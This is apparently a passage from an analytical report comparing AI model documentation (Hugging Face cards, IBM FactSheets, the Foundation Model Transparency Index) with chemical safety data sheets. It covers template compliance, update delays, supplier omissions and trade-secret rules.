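More than a million cards are too many to check by hand, so researchers look for measures that a computer can apply. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compares Hugging Face cards with a draft documentation standard from a consortium run by NIST, the US standards institute. In December 2025 the platform held 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881, or about a third, had no card. For the rest, Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded some 1.58 million card files. Fourteen of these took up 56.5 gigabytes, more than ten times as much as all the others together, because they contained the model's numbers instead of text. At the other extreme, Laufer and colleagues had found a card of 11 characters.

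Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared headings in two ways. They first joined each subheading to the heading above it, so that "Speed" under "Evaluation" became "Evaluation Speed". Their first measure was

100 × (length of the words shared with a template heading ÷ length of the card's heading),

and a score above 25 counted as a match. The second was based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one heading into another. They put the words in alphabetical order beforehand so that word order would not matter, converted the result to a scale of 0 to 100, and required at least 50. A card passed if just one of its headings matched.

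These tests covered only 147 cards, in three samples. By the first measure, 54% of the 39 most popular cards and 35% of 92 more typical ones had a heading that matched the draft's template for models. By the second measure, the rates were 44% and 29%.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz call one match the lowest bar for compliance. A card with the heading "Model weights" would pass the first test against the template heading "Model limitations", because both contain the word "model". Even an exact match on "Limitations" would not show whether the text below it was a page of test results or the word "none".

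For the full set of 1.58 million cards, they pooled all the text, counted how often each word occurred, and did the same for the draft. If *c* is a word's count in the cards and *t* its count in the draft, the cosine similarity is

Σ*ct* ÷ (√Σ*c*² × √Σ*t*²).

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. For the cards and the draft, it was 0.447. Bajcsy and Keyrouz describe this as an angle of about 45 degrees between the two sets of word counts, but the angle with that cosine is 63 degrees, so the cards and the draft are less alike than their description suggests.

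They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one set of word frequencies becomes a worse predictor of another. It was 15.2 when they used the draft's frequencies to predict those of the cards, and 5.8 when they did the reverse. This is unsurprising, since the cards contained 840,943 words that the draft, with a vocabulary of 305, did not use.

The two most frequent words in the cards were "information" and "needed", with "optional" and "section" close behind. These words most likely come from Hugging Face's blank template, which has "More Information Needed" wherever the developer hasn't written anything. If so, unfilled cards can make the collection look more like the draft, because the template and the draft share words such as "information", "model", "evaluation" and "limitations". Bajcsy and Keyrouz propose using frequent words from the cards to suggest updates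 to the draft, with people reviewing the changes. The reviewers would need to check that the suggestions did not come from unfilled template text.

The word counts need checking. According to them, words such as "available", "number" and "base" appear in the draft but in none of the cards, which is not credible for so large a collection.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz acknowledge that a real test of a card would be to follow its instructions, run the model and compare the results with those expected. Another option is to use human judgement, as in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), where four annotators rated whether each card gave full, partial or no information on 39 items. This takes far longer than counting words, but it resembles the ECHA inspectors' distinction between missing and inadequate entries.

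### Cards written by language models

A language model can fill in a whole template in minutes. Researchers have begun to build tools that do this, along with benchmarks such as *MetaGAI* (2026) to test them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tried two tools on 48 popular models with long, detailed cards. One tool rearranged the existing card under standard headings, and the other wrote a new card from the model's files and any associated papers. Both used older versions of Google's Gemini, so current models may make fewer mistakes.

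The first tool's instructions were to add nothing and to write "Not available" wherever the original card had no information. It kept most of the content and usually put it in the right place. But in 15 of the 48 cards it made up or expanded the list of intended users, typically with something like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards it copied the template's description of the ethics section into the section itself. It also added broad claims about safety practices to one card that had not mentioned them.

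The second tool had to cite a source for each statement and write "Insufficient information" where it had none. The reviewers, themselves language models, found no errors in 26 of its 48 cards and between one and three faulty subsections in each of the others. Toma and colleagues did not fully verify these verdicts. The tool left the caveats section empty in 12 cards, compared with three of the original cards. Leaving the section empty is better than inventing a caveat, but the developers evidently knew things about their models that were not in the files.

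Toma and colleagues also measured how close in meaning the new cards were to the originals and found an average similarity of 0.9. Some of the highest scores were for decision thresholds, a subsection that was empty in 45 of the 48 originals. Two cards that both lack an answer are very similar, so this measure, like the word counts, can give empty subsections a good score.

A program that fills in safety data sheets by selecting approved phrases can produce a vague entry or choose the wrong phrase, but it will not make up a glove test result. A language model could write "nitrile, 0.4 mm, 30 minutes" without any test to support it. Until now, a detailed entry has been some evidence that its author looked something up. An inspector who receives sheets written by language models would have to ask for the source of the figures.

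### Fixed or tailored templates

IBM's researchers prefer a separate template for each kind of reader. This should produce shorter and more relevant documents, but an inspector who receives a hundred FactSheets on different templates has no common standard for judging what is missing. A fixed template provides that standard, but it also contains headings that don't apply to every product, and people who get used to writing "not relevant" under those may do the same under headings that matter.

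Experience with chemical safety data sheets shows most clearly that a fixed form makes sheets easier to inspect and compare. ECHA could count faults in 197 sheets from 12 countries because the sheets had the same headings. Sheets also became more complete under the common format, although enforcement probably helped.

Half the sheets in the 2019 review had missing or inadequate advice on protective equipment, which also supports the complaint about routine answers. This does not show that the fixed headings caused the problem, since American sheets from before the GHS had no fixed order or wording and were often wrong too. The failures of those older sheets are not evidence against tailoring either, because suppliers mostly wrote them to suit themselves rather than interviewing readers as IBM recommends.

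European law requires some tailoring within the fixed form. Whoever writes a sheet must consider the needs and knowledge of the audience "as far as they are known", and advice on specific end uses must be "detailed and operational". In the 2019 review that advice was missing or inadequate in 24 of 70 sheets, and ECHA found that it was generally generic. In REF-5, most companies sent every customer the same annex of exposure scenarios. A company that sells xylene to thousands of customers can't interview them all, and neither can a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download. Interviewing readers was easier in IBM's healthcare trial, because they were colleagues.

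A short fixed core, with tailored sections for readers the supplier knows, would probably work better. The draft standard that Bajcsy and Keyrouz used has a similar structure, with main templates and extensions in appendices. The wording of the core questions would matter as much as their number. Many chemical suppliers fail to specify gloves as European law requires, but an inspector can tell them exactly what is missing. An inspector has nothing comparable to check under a heading such as "Limitations". An AI template could instead require the supplier to state which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and with what results, so a supplier that had run no tests would have to say so.

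## Sheets that are not updated

Even if a supplier names the right glove and backs it with a test, its sheet can become wrong if the facts change and nobody updates it. The supplier may change the recipe of its degreasing fluid, a toxicologist may find that an ingredient causes cancer, or a government may lower an exposure limit.

Some countries require the supplier to revise a sheet when something relevant happens, but the supplier may not notice the event. Others require a review after a fixed number of years, but the supplier can meet the deadline without checking anything.

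### Revising when something changes

An American supplier that learns significant information about a chemical's hazards, or about ways to protect against them, must add it to the sheet within three months. According to J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guidance, the original sheet is sufficient if the supplier learns nothing new. A company that has stopped making or importing the chemical can wait to update the sheet until it starts again.

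The three months begin when the supplier learns of the hazard, which may be long after a journal reported it. A company that reads the toxicological literature will therefore face the deadline sooner than a competitor that does not. To prove a violation, an inspector has to establish what the company knew and when.

The revised sheet must then reach the user. Under the inspection procedures that OSHA issued in 2026, the supplier sends it with the next shipment, or earlier if a customer asks. A workshop that orders xylene every month will have the new sheet within weeks, while one that bought a single drum may never get it. Employers only have to keep the latest version they have received and need not ask for a newer one. Even after the last deadline of the 2024 American rule, 19 May 2028, an employer may lawfully keep an old-format material safety data sheet for a product it has not received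 recently. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the employer keeps the old sheet and need not write a new one.

These delays add up along a supply chain. Suppose a xylene manufacturer learns of a new hazard and takes the full three months to revise its sheet. A paint manufacturer that buys xylene every quarter may wait another three months for the revised sheet, and then has three months to revise its own. A decorating firm that orders this paint once a year may wait another twelve months. Its painters learn of the hazard up to 21 months after the xylene manufacturer did, even though every company obeyed the law.

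In the EU, suppliers must update a sheet "without delay" when new information becomes available on hazards or on anything that may affect the protective measures, when an authorisation (permission to use a particularly dangerous substance) is granted or refused, and when a restriction is imposed, according to the text of the regulation in REACH Online's *Article 31*. They must send the new version free of charge to everyone they have supplied in the previous twelve months. The new version must show the revision date and what the supplier has changed, according to *Questions and Answers* from the Irish Health and Safety Authority (HSA).

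The European rule covers a workshop that bought a single drum, but only if it did so within the past year. A drum of solvent can easily stand in a storeroom for longer. "Without delay" is also hard to enforce because it sets no specific deadline.

### Reviewing by the calendar

Australian manufacturers and importers must review each sheet at least every five years. They must also amend it whenever necessary, for example when they change the formulation, so the review serves to catch changes they have missed. Safe Work Australia's code of practice requires the sheet to state the date of its last review. This makes the rule easy to enforce, since even a worker with no knowledge of toxicology can read a date.

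WorkSafe ACT's *Management of hazardous chemicals in the education industry* describes an inspection campaign in the Australian Capital Territory. Employers had to have a safety data sheet from the last five years for every hazardous chemical on the premises. Inspectors issued 22 improvement notices, 40% of which concerned safety data sheets. The same regulation also covers missing sheets and sheets without an Australian address, so these notices do not show how many sheets were too old.

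Under the Australian rules, a company that has not made or imported a chemical for five years no longer has to review its sheet or supply a copy. A school with an old bottle of that chemical still needs a recent sheet, but nobody has to write one.

Canada abolished its three-year limit on suppliers' sheets in 2015, when it adopted the GHS, according to *Why Canada's SDSs Still Require a 3-Year Update Cycle*, an article from the consultancy The Compliance Center. Suppliers now have 90 days to add new data that change the product's classification or how people should handle it. Until the new sheet is ready, they must give customers the data separately, as OHS Insider explains. This requirement is a useful addition to a rule that ties updates to events, because customers learn of a hazard while the supplier is still revising the sheet.

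Canada probably dropped the three-year limit to match the American rule, which sets no expiry date. *WHMIS 2015 Update* (Miller-Lee, 2016), a Health Canada presentation, explained that one sheet could now meet both countries' requirements, as part of a joint plan to align their regulations. A Canadian expiry date would have forced suppliers to reissue unchanged American sheets for Canadian customers. This reason concerns the cost of trade and does not imply that the three-year limit had failed to keep sheets accurate.

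Seven provinces and territories, including British Columbia and Nova Scotia, still require employers to hold sheets no more than three years old. An employer there may have to ask for a new sheet that federal law does not require the supplier to write. The Compliance Center advises suppliers who sell there to review and update all their sheets every three years.

The easiest way to meet an update schedule is to change only the date on the sheet. This can be worse than not touching the sheet, because readers can at least tell from an old date that the contents may be out of date.

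### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a fact on the sheet changes λ times a year on average, and that the supplier corrects the sheet *d* years after a change. The sheet is right for 1/λ years on average, then wrong for *d* years, and then the cycle starts again. The share of the time that it is wrong is

*d* ÷ (1/λ + *d*) = λ*d* ÷ (1 + λ*d*).

If the fact changes once in ten years and the supplier takes three months to update the sheet, λ is 0.1 and *d* is 0.25. The sheet is then wrong for 0.025 ÷ 1.025 of the time, or about 2%. If the fact changes twice a year and the supplier still takes three months, the sheet is wrong for 0.5 ÷ 1.5 of the time, or a third.

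The formula assumes that the sheet is correct at the start, that changes come at random but at a steady average rate, and that each correction covers every change up to that day. The last assumption is generous, because a supplier that takes three months to process a change will probably miss one made the week before a correction. If each change instead takes three months to process separately, the share is 1 − e^(−λ*d*). This gives 39% instead of 33% for two changes a year, but makes almost no difference for one change in ten years.

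A supplier that corrects its sheet only at reviews *T* years apart needs a different formula. If each review catches every change, the sheet is wrong for

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ λ*T*

of the time. The table compares the two kinds of rule, using the first formula for corrections after a change.

| How often the fact changes | Corrected after 3 months | Corrected after 20 months | Reviewed every 3 years | Reviewed every 5 years |
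|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 2% | 14% | 14% | 21% |
| Once a year | 20% | 63% | 68% | 80% |
| Twice a year | 33% | 77% | 83% | 90% |

An event rule is much better than a calendar rule if suppliers notice the events. If a supplier never notices, *d* has no limit, and the sheet stays wrong after the first change. A review every five years would then help greatly with a fact that changes once in ten years, but hardly at all with one that changes twice a year. This is a good reason to combine the rules, as Australia does.

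These percentages are for a single fact. A sheet with ten independent facts, each wrong 2.4% of the time, has at least one error about 22% of the time. The delay also has to include delivery time for the result to apply to the reader's copy and not just the supplier's.

### How late the revisions are

The changes in the table are invented, but the 20-month delay comes from *Chemical Industry Takes 20 Months to Update Safety Documents* (Khan, 2026). The paper reported how suppliers responded when ECHA added substances to its Candidate List, the EU's list of substances of very high concern. The study, by SDS Manager, which sells a platform for managing safety data sheets, covered 8,611 pairings of a sheet with a newly listed substance. In 61.6% of them the supplier had not revised the sheet since the listing, and in the rest the median delay was 609 days.

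One solvent, n-hexane, may account for most of the unrevised sheets. ECHA listed it, a substance that can damage workers' nerves, on 4 February 2026. After 97 days, suppliers had revised 40 of the 3,774 sheets for products containing it. Judging by the dates the study covered, these sheets are among the 8,611 pairings. If all of them are, they make up 70% of the unrevised ones, and without them the unrevised share drops from 61.6% to about a third. The 61.6% figure would then mainly describe how suppliers behaved in the first three months after a single listing.

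The study could also make suppliers look more prompt than they were. It apparently counted any revision after the listing, even if the supplier made it for another reason. Its median leaves out the sheets that nobody had revised yet, some of which will take far longer than 609 days. More than half of the unrevised n-hexane sheets had gone over five years without an update, so their suppliers had stopped maintaining them well before ECHA acted.

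The study is stronger evidence that suppliers were slow to update their sheets than that they broke the law or put anyone in danger. Khan cites the REACH article on substances in finished objects, not the one that requires suppliers to update safety data sheets. Listing a substance is an official decision and does not necessarily reveal a new hazard. If a sheet already warned of nerve damage, the delay may have done its readers little harm.

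Suppliers based in the EU had revised 48% of their sheets, compared with 34% for American suppliers selling into Europe, and the EU suppliers' median delay was 229 days shorter. American companies may follow European decisions less closely, or the two groups may sell different substances.

There is less evidence on the sheets that workplaces keep. For *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials*, Kim and Yu (2016) collected 125 sheets from 31 Korean workplaces. They found that most were not regularly updated and lacked information on hazards, and only four used the word "nanomaterial". An old sheet can still be accurate, but knowledge of nanomaterial hazards was changing quickly.

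A company's safety data sheets can also stop matching the chemicals it has in stock. For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Hazardous Chemical Exposure Control System*, researchers asked a South Korean semiconductor manufacturer in 2015 for a list of its chemicals and their sheets. In some cases the two did not match, because the company had phased out the chemical or the sheet was out of date. The researchers had to contact the company several times to get an accurate list.

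Sheets go out of date partly because of how suppliers organise their work. On its podcast about the 2023 inspections, ECHA reported that around 19% of suppliers had no special routine for updating sheets and sending them to customers from the past twelve months. At these companies, a revision presumably depends on somebody remembering to make it. The figure does not show how well the other suppliers' routines worked.

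The documents behind the sheets go out of date too. European companies must update their registrations, including the chemical safety reports that many copy their exposure scenarios from. *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments* discusses research that tested how well the standard computer models estimate workers' exposure. The researchers worked for an authority that could read the registrations, and they found no company that had changed its safety assessment because of the new findings. A supplier can therefore keep its sheet consistent with its report while both use an estimate that later research has called into question.

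### A new format and new hazard classes

Suppliers did much better with the new European format. The European Commission adopted it in June 2020 and allowed the old format until 31 December 2022. In 2023, 87% of the sheets inspectors checked had all the required elements.

Updating a safety data sheet to a new format is easier than updating it for a new hazard. Suppliers knew the date of the format change two and a half years ahead, and a software company could update thousands of sheets by altering one template, without anyone learning more about the chemicals. Suppliers failed to comply far more often with the new rules that did require such knowledge, such as those on nanoforms and endocrine disruption.

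The EU is now phasing in hazard classes that will test this again. They cover endocrine disruptors and substances that persist in the environment and either accumulate in living things or spread through water. The classes became compulsory on 1 May 2026 for mixtures new to the market and on 1 November 2026 for substances already on sale before May 2025, according to *1 in 3 EU Safety Data Sheets Failed ECHA's Compliance Check* (Iqbal, 2026), another article from SDS Manager. It is too early for inspection results.

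The order of these dates makes delays likely. A company that launched a paint in May had to classify it under the new classes, while the makers of its older ingredients had until November to do the same. The United States chose the opposite order for its 2024 rule. Suppliers of substances had to comply by 19 May 2026, and suppliers of mixtures have until 19 November 2027, so an American paint manufacturer has eighteen months to use its suppliers' new sheets. OSHA also tells manufacturers not to save up their revisions. Each sheet is due within three months after the company has the hazard information for all the ingredients.

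### A new FactSheet for every change

The flash point of xylene does not change, but the supplier of an AI service may retrain its model every month. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues proposed that any change to the service should lead to a new version of its FactSheet, and that the supplier should never alter old versions. The supplier could add further test results to an existing version but could not remove any. They also imagined suppliers posting FactSheets to a blockchain, a shared record that no single company can rewrite.

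One purpose of a FactSheet is to let people find out which version of a service was running on any past date. If a bank's model refused someone a loan in March, an investigator in November needs the FactSheet that was current in March. Similarly, American employers may have to keep superseded safety data sheets as a record of what their workers were exposed to.

The rule is stronger than its chemical counterparts in one respect, because an AI supplier already knows when it has changed its own service, while a chemical supplier has to learn of a toxicologist's discovery. The AI supplier can also eliminate the delay by not releasing a version until its FactSheet is ready. If a service changes every month and the FactSheet follows a month later, the formula gives a document that is wrong half the time. With a delay of one day, it is wrong about 3% of the time.

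These figures assume that every change makes something in the FactSheet false. Many will not, since retraining a model doesn't change its purpose or the supplier's address. The formula therefore works better when applied to each entry separately, with a high λ for test scores and a low λ for the purpose.

The rule could take a lot of work to follow. In the healthcare trial of IBM's method, one hospital model was already in its 21st version, and its team spent 33 hours on a single FactSheet. At that rate, a FactSheet for every version would have taken almost 700 hours. Later versions would need less work because the team could start from the previous document, but reusing it can also leave old test results in the description of a new model.

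Suppliers could save work by deciding that small changes do not require an updated sheet. Arnold and colleagues wrote "any changes", without a lower limit. A supplier might reasonably ask whether this includes a stricter content filter, a new standing instruction to the model or a move to different computers. The chemical rules let a supplier ignore information that is not significant, and an AI rule would probably need a similar threshold. A threshold based on test results would be harder to abuse than one based on the supplier's opinion of the change.

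### Hosted and downloaded models

A new FactSheet also has to reach the people who rely on the old one, but the 2018 proposal does not require anyone to send it to them. How serious this is depends on where the model runs.

Suppose a city sorts photographs of damaged property with a model that a supplier hosts on its own computers. The supplier replaces the model with a version that is better on average but worse on pictures taken in the dark. Because the city's software still sends photographs to the same address, the staff may notice nothing until repair crews start going to the wrong places. The supplier knows who its customers are from their accounts, so it could send each of them the new FactSheet, as European chemical suppliers do.

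If the city had downloaded the model instead, its copy would stay the same, like a drum of xylene in a storeroom, and the original card would still describe it. But a developer who later discovered a fault might have no way of telling the city, since anyone can download a public model without leaving contact details.

The causes of outdated documents are therefore present in AI, but it is harder to say how many AI documents are outdated. There seem to be no counts of outdated model cards or system cards like those for safety data sheets. Model cards would be the easiest to study because Hugging Face keeps a dated history of the files in each public repository. A program could find the models whose developers changed the weights after last editing the card. Someone would then have to read a sample of those cards, because a card that is older than its model may still be correct. For a hosted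 model, an outsider would have to repeat the same tests every few weeks and compare the results with the published document.

The headings in one of IBM's own FactSheets give a reader no way to tell whether IBM still maintains the document. Richards and colleagues reproduce this FactSheet, which describes the Object Detector, a model from IBM's public catalogue that finds objects in pictures. Its fifteen headings include one for contact information but none for a version number or revision date. Arnold and colleagues had suggested asking when the supplier last updated its models, but the ten questions for the catalogue omit this. The FactSheet also links to a running copy of the model and a web demonstration, so it will become inaccurate as soon as IBM shuts those pages down, even if the model never changes.

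### What software can keep up to date

A service that retrains itself every day would need 365 FactSheets a year, which no team could write by hand. Arnold and colleagues expected software to record most of the information while developers built the service, and they envisioned automating nearly the whole FactSheet. Two years later, Richards and colleagues were more cautious, noting that only a knowledgeable person can supply some of the facts.

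| Fact | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Version, training date, settings | Record them each time someone trains the model | Enter any work done outside the system |
| Score on a fixed test | Repeat the test on every version | Notice that the test no longer resembles real use |
| Accuracy in use | Compare answers with outcomes, if the outcomes become known | Check a sample if they do not |
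| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Carry the old text forward | Decide whether it still holds |
| Newly discovered misuse | Count cases of a known pattern | Recognise a new pattern and describe it |

Test scores are the part of a factsheet best suited to automatic updating, but the software has to keep the old scores when it adds new ones. IBM's current product overwrites some pre-release results, which the 2018 rule was meant to prevent. A customer needs both the old and new scores to tell whether the model has got worse.

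A repeated test can also be misleading. If researchers discover that a popular test contains wrong answers, every FactSheet that reports a score on it needs a correction, even though no model has changed. Software would run the faulty test again. European chemical companies had the same problem when research cast doubt on the exposure models behind their safety reports.

An AI service can become less accurate when the data it receives changes. A model trained to detect insurance fraud on claims from 2024 may miss new kinds of fraud in 2026. Arnold and colleagues call this dataset shift, and they suggest comparing a service's performance in use with its performance during development. This works if the supplier eventually learns which claims were fraudulent. But their rule requires a new FactSheet only when the supplier changes the service, so even a large drop in accuracy does not by itself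 require one.

Misuse is even harder to detect automatically. Suppose an employer uses a transcription service to monitor its workers' private calls. The supplier's software receives ordinary sound files and returns ordinary text, and every automatic test gives the same score as before. Somebody has to tell the supplier about the misuse, and a person there has to decide whether the FactSheet should warn against it. The supplier is in the same position as an American chemical company, whose three months to update a safety data sheet start only when it learns of the hazard.

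Automatic updates could make such an omission harder to notice. If software refreshes the test scores every night and puts a new date at the top, a list of unsuitable uses from three years ago will look current. Each entry written by a person should therefore have its own date, which changes only when someone reviews that entry.

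## Hazards left out by the supplier

A safety data sheet may be vague or out of date because the supplier was careless, or because the supplier left out a warning that could hurt sales. Regulators need to know which, because a better form helps a careless supplier but does little to stop a dishonest one.

### What the seller can decide

Suppose a solvent caused tumours in one rat study but not in another. Under self-classification, the company that sells it weighs the two studies itself. It can classify the solvent as a presumed carcinogen, which requires the hazard statement H350, "May cause cancer", or choose the lower category, which requires H351, "Suspected of causing cancer". It can also decide that the evidence is too weak for either and give no cancer warning.

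A buyer comparing two degreasers will probably avoid the one labelled H350 ("may cause cancer"). In the EU, employers must also replace such a substance with a safer one where technically possible. The supplier therefore loses sales if it judges the evidence strictly. It can avoid this without lying by giving more weight to the reassuring study, and an inspector may well find that reasonable.

Suppliers also have a reason to overstate hazards, because an injured worker can sue over a missing warning. This reason is stronger for burns, which appear at once and have an obvious cause, than for cancer, the hazard that deters buyers most. Cancer is one of the hardest hazards to trace back to a supplier, because it may appear twenty years after exposure in someone who has handled dozens of products.

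### A software check of 655 sheets

The BlueGreen Alliance, an American coalition of labour unions and environmental organisations, looked for such omissions with Clearya, a company that screens product ingredients for harmful chemicals. In *Obstructing the Right to Know*, Brody, Avila and colleagues report that 30% of 655 sheets had inaccurate hazard warnings. Kolp, Williams and Burtan had earlier reviewed only 150 sheets, but they assessed more of each sheet's contents.

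Brody and colleagues started with chemicals that authorities had linked to cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. They selected 100 for which at least three authoritative bodies agreed on the hazards. They dropped those with low American production and imports, fewer than 30 English-language sheets, or little practical use. This left 34, including benzene, formaldehyde and vinyl chloride. Clearya's software extracted the text of each sheet and checked heading 2 for the warnings warranted by the authorities' findings.

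| Hazard | Sheets that needed a warning | Without it, all regions | United States | Asia-Pacific | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 512 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Harm to fertility or the unborn child | 372 | 21% | 22% | 27% | 10% |
| Organ damage from repeated exposure | 278 | 13% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| Genetic mutations | 172 | 9% | 7% | 11% | Not reported |

The 13% for organ damage includes inaccurate warnings as well as missing ones.

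These chemicals are among the best studied in the world, so ignorance is a poor excuse for most of the omissions. But the test also covered some hazards that are missing from the EU's harmonised classifications. Of 28 sheets for DEHP, a plastic softener, 16 had no cancer warning. Of 20 sheets for 1,3-butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, 15 had no warning of reproductive harm. The EU list classifies DEHP for reproductive harm but not cancer, and butadiene for cancer but not reproductive harm, so a European supplier could copy the list exactly and still fail the test.

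Such disagreements do not explain most of the result. Without DEHP, the share of sheets lacking a cancer warning drops from 15% to about 13%. Without butadiene, the share lacking a warning of reproductive harm drops from 21% to about 18%.

The software may have made mistakes too, for example if a sheet's warning was part of an image. Brody and colleagues do not report how often a human reader agreed with the software.

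The organisations behind the study had an interest in finding errors. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association of American chemical makers, had argued that OSHA's rules were enough to protect workers, and Brody and colleagues wrote their report partly to rebut this. They were also developing a tool to check sheets automatically, which more people would want if errors were common. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but they probably influenced the report's language. One heading is "The Chemical Industry is Hiding the Ball", although the software could detect missing warnings but not why they were missing. The press release, BlueGreen Alliance's *New Analysis Finds 30% of Chemical Safety Data Sheets Tested Include Inaccurate Hazard Warnings* (2022), calls the findings preliminary.

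The chemical industry does not seem to have published a reply. The nearest thing is a letter from a year earlier on the website of HCPA (2021), a trade association for household and commercial products. The letter opposes an OSHA proposal to require new "downstream information" under heading 2, on the grounds that this would create "an impossible situation" for manufacturers, presumably because they cannot know everything their customers will do with a chemical. That is a fair point about unusual uses, but it would not justify leaving a cancer warning off a benzene sheet.

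### How to tell intent from error

Benzene irritates the skin and causes cancer. The EU's harmonised classification lists both hazards in the same entry, so both are equally easy to look up. A careless supplier should therefore miss them about equally often, while a supplier worried about sales would mainly leave out the cancer warning.

Suppose an auditor finds 40 benzene sheets that omit exactly one of the two warnings. If carelessness were the only cause, about 20 would lack the cancer warning. The chance that 30 or more would lack it is about one in a thousand, so that result would be strong evidence against simple carelessness.

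Brody and colleagues checked only for long-term hazards, so they could not compare how often sheets left out long-term and short-term ones. They do describe two sheets that gave short-term hazards but left out long-term ones. The sheet for vinyl chloride warned of irritation to the skin, eyes and lungs but not of cancer. The sheet for benzene warned of irritation and of harm from swallowing, skin contact or inhalation, but not of cancer, mutations or organ damage. They picked these examples from nearly 200 faulty sheets, and the software they used would not have detected a sheet that left out only short-term hazards.

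The benzene sheet also seems to have been unusual. The percentages in the table correspond to about 206 missing or inaccurate warnings on roughly 197 faulty sheets, or about one per faulty sheet, although sheets in the study needed an average of two warnings about long-term hazards. A supplier that wanted its product to look safe would gain little by removing one serious warning and leaving another.

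Other results also suggest that suppliers left out information by mistake rather than to protect sales. Suppliers omitted reproductive harm more often than cancer, although a cancer warning probably hurts sales most. The glutaraldehyde supplier in the British hospital catalogue left out irritation but kept a more alarming warning. Many sheets in ECHA's 2019 review had a missing or inadequate emergency telephone number, an omission that would not increase sales.

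The lower European rates for reproductive harm and organ damage fit both explanations, because an official list makes a hazard easier to look up and an omission easier to detect and punish. The gap of three percentage points for cancer is too small to mean much in a study of this size.

If an auditor found that suppliers understated hazards far more often than they overstated them, this would not prove intent. Suppose a company's staff wrongly add a hazard to 10% of its sheets and wrongly omit one from another 10%. An unnecessary cancer warning reduces sales, so the sales department complains and the company corrects 80% of the wrongly added hazards. Hardly anyone complains about a missing warning, so the company corrects only 20% of the omissions. That leaves unnecessary warnings on 2% of its sheets and missing warnings on 8%, a ratio of four to one in the company's favour, even though nobody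 meant to mislead anyone.

Commercial interest can therefore affect which errors get corrected, even if it doesn't affect which errors people make. To show that an omission was deliberate, an auditor would need evidence of what the supplier knew. Such evidence could include a hazard warning that the company gave in one country but not in another, a sheet it left unchanged after a customer reported an omission, or a fuller list of hazards that it gave to a poison centre but not to its customers. ECHA found mismatches between sheets and poison centre notifications, but its figures do not show which document had the fuller warnings.

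### What a supplier may keep secret

An American manufacturer or importer may also legally withhold an ingredient's identity, its exact concentration, or both as a trade secret. OSHA's 2026 inspection procedures require the supplier to then write "trade secret" under heading 3 and still give any exposure limit for the ingredient. The supplier must also disclose the ingredient's hazards. For example, a paint supplier may withhold the name of a solvent but must still warn painters that it irritates the lungs.

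Under the 2012 rule, a supplier that kept a concentration secret did not have to give even an approximate figure. The 2024 revision requires the supplier to give one of thirteen ranges, from 0.1–1% to 80–100%. The supplier must choose the narrowest range that fits, so an ingredient at 6% must be listed as 3–7% rather than 5–10%. If the concentration varies between 4% and 9%, neither range covers it, and the supplier may combine the two into 3–10%.

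Suppliers cannot claim a concentration below 0.1% as a trade secret if the ingredient contributes to the product's classification as a health hazard, but they can still claim the ingredient's identity as one. Suppliers of mixtures must follow the new rule from 19 November 2027.

Some people can demand the full information. If a doctor treating a patient declares a medical emergency, the manufacturer must disclose the secret immediately and may not dispute the emergency. When there is no emergency, exposed workers, their representatives and health professionals can ask in writing, and can go to OSHA if the supplier refuses. OSHA's inspectors can also demand the information.

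These rules seem a reasonable compromise for a worker who knows to ask, but they make wrongful omissions harder to detect. Clearya's software could look for a missing cancer warning only because the product's chemicals were identified. If a supplier withholds a carcinogen's name under heading 3 and leaves out the cancer warning under heading 2, an outside toxicologist has no way to notice the omission.

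*Hazard Classification of Household Chemical Products in Korea* had to exclude 34 of 267 cleaning and disinfecting products because their safety data sheets left out ingredients or gave inaccurate registry numbers for them. The researchers accuse companies of using "the excuse of confidentiality". The accusation may be right about the missing ingredients, but a wrong registry number could easily be a typing error.

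### What AI suppliers may leave out

Arnold and colleagues warned that AI suppliers should not choose their own performance measures, but the same proposal lets suppliers skip questions that do not apply to their service and withhold details for competitive reasons. In their example, the supplier of a service that detects fraudulent health insurance claims could keep the algorithm secret but should still name the class of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations. Like a prescribed concentration range, this gives the reader a less precise fact in place of the secret one.

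Letting the supplier decide which questions apply is riskier. Most developers whom Hind and colleagues asked about bias apparently believed that the question did not apply, but a supplier that knew its model was biased could give the same answer. If the supplier skips the question, readers cannot tell whether it kept the answer secret, thought the question irrelevant or forgot to answer, whereas a chemical supplier that keeps information secret has to write "trade secret".

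Arnold and colleagues expected competition to reward openness. They wanted FactSheets to prevent a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so will not pay more for the good ones. Brody and colleagues describe the same kind of market failure in chemicals. Competition can prevent it only if buyers notice that information is missing and choose another supplier.

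### How much the large AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which many AI products depend. Researchers from Stanford and other universities award a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company earns points for disclosure, not safety, and can earn some of them by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it.

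| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in openness. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that 55 of the 100 indicators were new and others were stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

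Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. For six companies that did not submit a report, the researchers gathered public information themselves.

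The kinds of information that companies disclosed are better evidence of their motives than the averages are.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
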